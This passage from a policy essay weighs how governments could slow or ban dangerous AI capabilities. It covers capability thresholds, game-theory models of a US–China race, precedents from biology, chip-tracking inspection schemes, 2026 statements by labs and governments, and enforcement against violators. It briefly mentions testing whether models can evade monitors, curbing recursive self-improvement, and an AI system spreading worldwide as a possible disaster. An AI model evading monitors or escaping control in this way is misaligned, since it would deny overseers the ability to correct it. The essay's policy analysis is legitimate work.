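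But loss takes no account of what a model learns afterwards. Kaplan made this point with four of OpenAI's own models, scored on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Faisal gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

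A loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that limiting loss alone could push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which might produce less safe models.

Kaplan would instead combine tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would verify the results. This is a good basis for deciding when to slow down. It works less well for a capability that nobody should build, because some of the results would be available only after the model had been built.

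The amount of computing used in training could still serve as an early signal. Any run above a fairly low limit would require an inspection before it started. Inspectors could check the training data for hazardous biology, ask how much of the work AI systems would do unsupervised, and test copies of the weights saved during training. The developer would have to stop well before a copy reached a prohibited ability, because reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability late in training, as the scores of GPT-4o and o3 suggest.

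## Whether a decision not to build could hold

A law against designing pathogens with AI, or against recursive self-improvement, binds only the developers that government can enforce it against. If the United States passed such a law and China didn't, American companies would have to stop while Chinese companies could continue. The earlier comparison of risks treated a rival mainly as a second source of accidents, but governments also fear that a rival would use the capability against them. This fear is the main reason to doubt that a decision not to build could last.

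### The race as a game

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build a dangerous capability without knowing what the other will do. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a country that builds alone gains 10 and the other loses 20, because falling behind usually hurts more than getting ahead helps. If both build, neither has an advantage. Each country that builds also creates a chance of a catastrophe that would strike both. The table gives the results for countries A and B, in that order. The catastrophe risk from each builder adds an average loss for each country of 5 in the middle column and 15 in the last.

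| | Small danger (5 per builder) | Large danger (15 per builder) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A builds | 5, −25 | −5, −35 |
| Only B builds | −25, 5 | −35, −5 |
| Both build | −10, −10 | −30, −30 |

With the small danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether B holds back (5 instead of 0) or builds (−10 instead of −25). B faces the same choice, so both build and each loses 10, though both would prefer that neither built and neither lost anything.

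When the danger is large, a country that builds alone loses 5, because the catastrophe would strike the builder too. It will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to build, it will build too, because losing 30 is better than losing 35. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays in place.

In a stag hunt, mutual restraint can last without punishment as long as each country is confident enough that the other is holding back. Each has to think this more likely than not if the danger is 15, and has to be more than 90 percent sure of it if the danger is 11. So inspection is most valuable when the danger only slightly outweighs the prize.

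Inspection can also help in a prisoner's dilemma if countries caught cheating are penalized. A country that cheats in the small-danger case gains 5. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, a penalty greater than 10 makes cheating a loss on average.

Nobody knows how large the danger is, though, and two governments may estimate it differently. If Washington puts it at 5 and Beijing at 15, Washington will build regardless of what Beijing does, and Beijing will see this and build too. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*), a view that makes sense if the danger is small.

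The table also leaves out benefits that both countries would share, such as new medicines. If these benefits were worth more than 10 to each country when both built, both would be better off building in the small-danger case, and there would be no dilemma. Many opponents of a ban believe roughly this.

Companies face similar incentives, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. But a government can punish a company that cheats, whereas nobody has that authority over the United States and China.

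### Earlier attempts at restraint

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance. Scientists seem to have complied. Seven months later, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the danger. The pause held because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody had a product to sell. Scientists also knew a meeting was coming, which made it easier to wait.

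The US government's pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted longer, from October 2014 to December 2017. Officials stopped paying for new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. They could enforce this easily because they controlled the grants, but the pause didn't cover privately funded or foreign laboratories. It ended when officials introduced a review procedure for such proposals, although scientists still disagreed about whether the work was worth the risk.

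Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, nearly 30 years after Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep. Hardly anyone wants to clone a human, which explains this better than the law does. Dolly was the one success in 277 attempts, most people find the idea of a cloned child repellent, and couples who want children have safer options. Dozens of countries prohibit reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, and the United Nations declaration of 2005 against human cloning isn't binding.

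A scientist with a stronger motive broke a similar taboo. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists urged their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread almost unchecked. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves and stopped. Researchers have heeded the call for two years, but that is weak evidence that a decision not to build can last, because the scientists thought such bacteria were at least a decade away. Their timing is still worth copying, because they spoke up before any company had a product to defend.

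The Biological Weapons Convention is a much more worrying precedent. The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969, and the treaty, which took effect in 1975, banned members from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes disguised as civilian. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

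The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could cheat for nearly two decades with little risk. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. A stag hunt breaks down in this way when nobody can check whether the others are cooperating. The convention probably helped discourage many other countries from starting programmes, but if a capability could cause a global catastrophe, one large violator would be enough to bring it about.

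In these cases, restraint depended more on what people could gain by breaking it than on how strict the wording was. Cloning and mirror bacteria offered little, and the two research pauses were meant to be temporary. The Soviet Union broke a binding treaty because it expected a military advantage.

### How AI compares

AI offers much more than a military advantage. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected Chinese investment in 2025 at $98 billion. According to the paper, each country believes superintelligence could give it an advantage its rival couldn't match. The temptation to break a ban depends on what it covers. A company would lose little by leaving out pathogen design, but giving up recursive self-improvement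 could slow its progress on everything it makes.

Large-scale training is easier to see than a germ-weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine plant. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10^26 operations would keep about 29,000 of them busy for 100 days. They would draw about 40 megawatts, enough for some 30,000 American homes. A building like that would be hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company, but nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a prohibited model or serving customers.

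AI is also much easier to copy than anything in the earlier cases. Inspectors can destroy a stockpile of anthrax and check that it is gone, but a single hidden disk can preserve a model that took a year to train. A ban on AI therefore has to prevent the first copy from being made, so early detection matters more than it did for biological weapons.

### Checking compliance

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes what governments would need to enforce a halt. It starts with chips, because governments can count and inspect them. Manufacturers would report where each shipment went, operators would gather the chips in registered data centres, and inspectors would check the chips there against the records.

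Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. To limit training, they could cap the amount of computing for each run. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group can answer users' questions by itself. This distinction is becoming less clear because, in reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

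If a dangerous model already existed, a ban on training would come too late, so limits on inference would matter. They would also be more intrusive than limits on training. Inspectors can enforce a training limit by watching for a few enormous runs, but they would need to know what many ordinary customers were doing to find prohibited uses of an existing model.

The MIRI researchers rated how close each measure was to working in 2025:

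| Task | No technological obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Moving chips into registered data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Controlling chip production | Watching for new factories; verifying that a factory has shut | Inspecting working factories | Checking control features built into new chips |
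| Limiting use | Setting a compute limit; controls at the data centre | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Controls inside ordinary chips or their software |
| Preventing spread | Limiting open-weight releases | Securing weights | Models that run only on approved chips |

Inspectors already apply most of the measures in the left-hand column to other goods. These measures would have been enough to expose something as large as the Soviet programme, though not to examine every workload. The researchers also describe a simpler plan, a worldwide halt to making new AI chips. Only a few dozen factories make advanced chips, and rival governments could check from satellite images and electricity use that these had shut. The halt would leave existing chips running, and it would be a drastic step for an industry that also makes chips for many other purposes.

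MIRI researchers have also drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's 2024 threshold. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. The two limits work well together, because a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would need about five years to reach the training limit. But the 16-chip threshold is so low that it would cover many university departments and small companies, and inspectors would have far more sites to visit than nuclear inspectors do.

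China and the United States both have reasons to refuse an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept giving outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to limit its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. The Chinese objection applies less to counting chips and measuring electricity, which reveal little about how a model works. An agreement could begin with these measures and leave closer inspection for later, although it would at first detect only large violations.

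### Objections to inspection

The most intrusive measures apply to people and ideas. To stop better algorithms from undermining a limit on chips, the MIRI researchers consider prohibiting some research on algorithms, tracking where leading researchers work, and monitoring their computers. A government could easily turn such monitoring against political opponents. Even a police state would struggle to enforce the prohibition, because it would have to stop people from having ideas that can fit on one page.

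Without such measures, the ban would weaken year by year. A run of 10^24 operations would need only about 290 H100s for 100 days and draw some 0.4 megawatts, about as much as a large supermarket. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, that site could match today's run of 10^26 operations in about four years. Inspectors could then no longer rely on looking for sites that use a power station's worth of electricity. A ban based on chips would therefore only delay dangerous capabilities, perhaps by five or ten years, and the case for it depends on researchers using those years to make AI safer.

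The MIRI researchers admit that these measures would greatly expand government authority over AI, but argue that regulating dangerous AI after it exists would require much more intrusive controls, if it were possible at all. This is a good argument for inspecting a few hundred large data centres now. It is less convincing for tracking researchers, because that would certainly be intrusive, and the later emergency might never happen.

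Inspection could also concentrate power. Whoever licenses data centres decides who may build advanced AI, and a body able to switch off chips remotely could threaten a country's economy. The draft treaty proposal acknowledges that it would create some openings for authoritarian rule, but argues that the present course creates more. It also concedes that inspections could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead. A partial remedy is to let inspectors count and report but not switch anything off, so that governments would have to act openly to punish anyone.

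Leading companies might use a slowdown to protect their position, since a limit that froze everyone in place would favor whoever was ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting Anthropic's chief executive set the terms, because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This is a strong objection to companies writing the rules, but Karpf still wants regulation to change what the market rewards.

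### Support and resistance in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that 1,386 of them have signed. The signatories warn that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

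As The Decoder points out, the signers want the ability to slow or stop AI development but do not call for a stop. Their request is closer to a break-the-glass power for the whole industry than to a decision not to build. It also doesn't commit them to anything, so they can keep developing new models after signing. Still, the signers include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording.

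John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge is useful in a stag hunt, where people who would prefer to hold back build anyway because they doubt that others feel the same. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort must be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

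Amodei went further on September 12, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps: outside evaluators working inside companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much, but that an extra year or two would now be valuable. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

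In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. That would be a narrow form of non-development, and it is notable because he heads a leading developer.

In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Beijing rejected the essay, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times'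 *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

The Chinese reaction is partly a negotiating position, but it points to a real conflict in the proposal. Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead. To Beijing, that looks more like an agreement to stay in second place than mutual restraint. The reply is that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without falling behind, whereas two equal rivals would both be afraid to. Both points may be right, in which case export controls make American restraint easier but a treaty with China harder.

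The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29 the president and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

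The United States and China made a more modest agreement during President Xi's visit to Washington in September. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence" only because Trump dislikes the term AI, so it doesn't show any agreement about superintelligence. Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

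Britain wants to turn that principle of human control into an international agreement. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
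- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails don't prohibit any capability, limit computing or set consequences for a country that ignored them. But Burnham warned that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a "dangerous tipping point", so negotiators could develop the first guardrail into a ban on unsupervised self-improvement. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

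The British government, which rejected a domestic shutdown power in September, has put an international agreement on AI regulation ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead the effort but needs the United States and China to join. Getting both to join will be difficult while they disagree about how large the danger is.

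### Treaties drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits will solve this. They argue that governments usually agree on strong rules only after a disaster, as they did on nuclear safety after Chernobyl and on banking after the 2008 financial crisis. So they recommend that diplomats draft AI agreements now and keep them ready until a crisis makes governments willing to sign.

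Chatham House's best example of an agreement drafted in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigerators. The United States had led work on a full draft years earlier, so countries could move quickly once they had the political will. Chatham House recommends that a draft agreement on AI settle the main obligations and technical language in advance, come in separate parts that negotiators can match to the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. The draft could also include "red lines", such as AI helping someone design a biological weapon. Crossing one would trigger agreed procedures.

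Drafting a treaty in advance is probably the most practical proposal available, because a government can help write one without admitting that it will ever need it. A draft could also change the outcome of a stag hunt, a situation in which each side would stop if the other did but may keep going for fear of stopping alone. After a bad incident, the United States and China might both want to stop, and a text ready to sign would let them do so together.

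But the plan relies on a crisis that is frightening enough to change minds and mild enough to leave time for a treaty. If the first serious disaster were a new pandemic, or an AI system that had already spread worldwide, even a good draft treaty would be of little use. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of warning the plan needs, but it produced only a dialogue and a hotline. The shock of a crisis also fades, and a crisis can divide governments as easily as unite them. Chatham House treats the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a cautionary example.

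Arranging inspections also takes longer than signing a treaty. Diplomats can draft a treaty in advance and hold it until it is needed, but a record of chip shipments will exist only if someone has been collecting it. The MIRI researchers want international tracking to begin soon because every year of unrecorded sales makes the count less reliable. Governments could start tracking chips without agreeing on any ban.

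### Stopping a violator

A ban would not remove the need for emergency powers. Suppose inspectors found 5,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse, apparently running a prohibited training job that would finish in three weeks. Somebody would need the right to enter, cut the power and secure the weights, because a six-month court case would end too late to stop the training.

Stopping the secret project would in some ways be easier than shutting down a popular model, because no hospital would depend on it and its weights might not have left the building. In the earlier example, a stop was worth ordering if the chance of disaster exceeded 2 percent. If stopping the secret project did only a tenth as much harm, the threshold would fall to 0.2 percent, so officials could act on fairly weak evidence.

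The response would be very different if the warehouse belonged to a foreign government. Negotiators would want it to escalate in steps, starting with a request for an explanation and an inspection within days, then trade sanctions and a halt to chip deliveries. The MIRI draft treaty would also allow cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force. Superintelligence Strategy, another plan the MIRI researchers describe, relies on such threats from the start. Each country would deter the others by being ready to sabotage their most dangerous projects.

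Sabotage or a military strike could start a war. If that made stopping 20 times as harmful as in the earlier example, the rule would require a 40 percent chance of disaster. The evidence would probably come from spies. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Governments made the opposite mistake with the Soviet germ programme, missing a huge violation for years. A treaty could reduce both errors by giving inspectors the right to visit any site at short notice and having independent experts publish their findings before anyone used force.

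The treaty would also have to say who decides when to enforce it. If the United Nations Security Council had to approve each measure, the United States or China could veto action against itself. If any member could act alone, a government might use a supposed violation as an excuse to attack a rival. The treaty could let a large majority of members approve sanctions without a veto, which would put real pressure on a small or medium-sized country. But nobody could safely use force against a nuclear power that was determined to build, so for the United States and China the ban would last only as long as each preferred it to a race.
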